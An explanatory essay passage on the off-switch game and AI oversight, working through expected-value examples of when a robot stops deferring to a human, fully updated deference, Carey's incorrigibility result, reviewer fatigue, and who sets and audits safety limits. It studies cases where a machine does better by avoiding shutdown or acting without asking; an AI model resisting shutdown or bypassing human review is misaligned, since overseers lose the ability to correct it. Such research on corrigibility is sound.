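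The mathematics does not protect $\alpha$ itself. Raising it from 10% to 30% in the table would let through 11 more of every 100 harmless requests, which would tempt any team that receives complaints about refusals. But to do so, somebody would have to change a stated limit on missed attacks, whereas the delivery robot's engineers lost their constraint while adjusting a weight to improve punctuality.

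### A human with an off switch

A person can also make the final decision, provided the machine has no incentive to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this condition in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know for certain how good the action would be for her.

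Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

More generally, if $U$ is the value of the action, then

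$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting for a perfect judge, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is never worse, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch. It defers because the human has information it lacks, whereas the Q-learning agent in the earlier gridworld left its switch alone only because its learning rule ignored interruptions.

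Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

Waiting is worth more than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. At an error rate of 10% it is worth 5, but at 50% it is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting.

The limit on the human's error rate $e$ depends on the robot's confidence. If the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least a half, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10p - 10e$. Waiting is better when $e < 1 - p$, so the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it always acted. For example, a robot that is 95% sure the action is good stops deferring to anyone whose error rate is above 5%.

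This is the basis of a well-known objection by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people about what they want, it gains nothing more by deferring to them. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly. But if its designers had given it the wrong way of learning values, it would have no further reason to let people switch it off when they most needed to.

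*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in the robot's model of rewards can remove its incentive to defer. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, the true probability is still 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works. This would bring the off switch closer to the Simplex design.

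Other objections concern what the two players know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) find that a machine with information the human lacks may do best to avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. For example, the human might stop a useful repair because she can't see the fault it would fix. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that a machine may not value learning in the way the game assumes, and that even if it does, it may not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

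Human error also depends on how the system uses people. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as the session went on. If a human in the game missed 86% of bad actions and approved every good one, waiting would still be worth about 2.5, slightly more than acting. But if she also rejected more than about 9% of the good actions, the robot would do better without her. A robot that asks about everything could therefore tire its human so much that it would do better to act without asking.

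Developers can tune a human arbiter without changing any software objective. How often she says no depends partly on how many requests they send her, how much time they give her and which option they make the default.

### Who sets the limit

All of these designs leave an important choice to a person or an institution. An engineer picks the assumed braking rate, a designer sets the tolerance, an operator chooses $\alpha$, and a company decides when its agents have to ask a person. Developers could add another arbiter to supervise that choice, but a person or an institution would have to choose the new arbiter's objective, and the same would be true of every further layer.

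Accountability for that choice depends partly on whether other people can see it. Auditors can compare a stated limit of 10% missed attacks with test results. They can do much less with a vague instruction to balance safety and helpfulness, or with a weight that the company doesn't publish.

It also matters who benefits from loosening the limit. If the team responsible for punctuality can change the robot's braking assumptions, the proof gives the public little protection. A separate safety team that could refuse the change would help, though its members would still work for the same company.

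Anyone who changes a limit should also have to report how the change affects safety. Anthropic gave no miss rates when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology guard, so outsiders could see the benefit of the change but could not judge its effect on safety.

Microsoft invited the public to comment on its draft code for six weeks. BNN Bloomberg reports that the open questions included how a model should interact with someone in a sensitive state. This consultation lets outsiders influence the rules, but Microsoft still decides which comments to accept, and it doesn't show whether the finished models follow the code. To check and enforce that, someone outside the company would need access to the models and the power to make the company act on the results.

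Outside control can also go wrong. Anthropic says the stricter cybersecurity classifier it trained for Fable 5 under government pressure added false alarms but little protection. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and without published figures for both missed attacks and false alarms, outsiders can't tell whether the company or the government was right.
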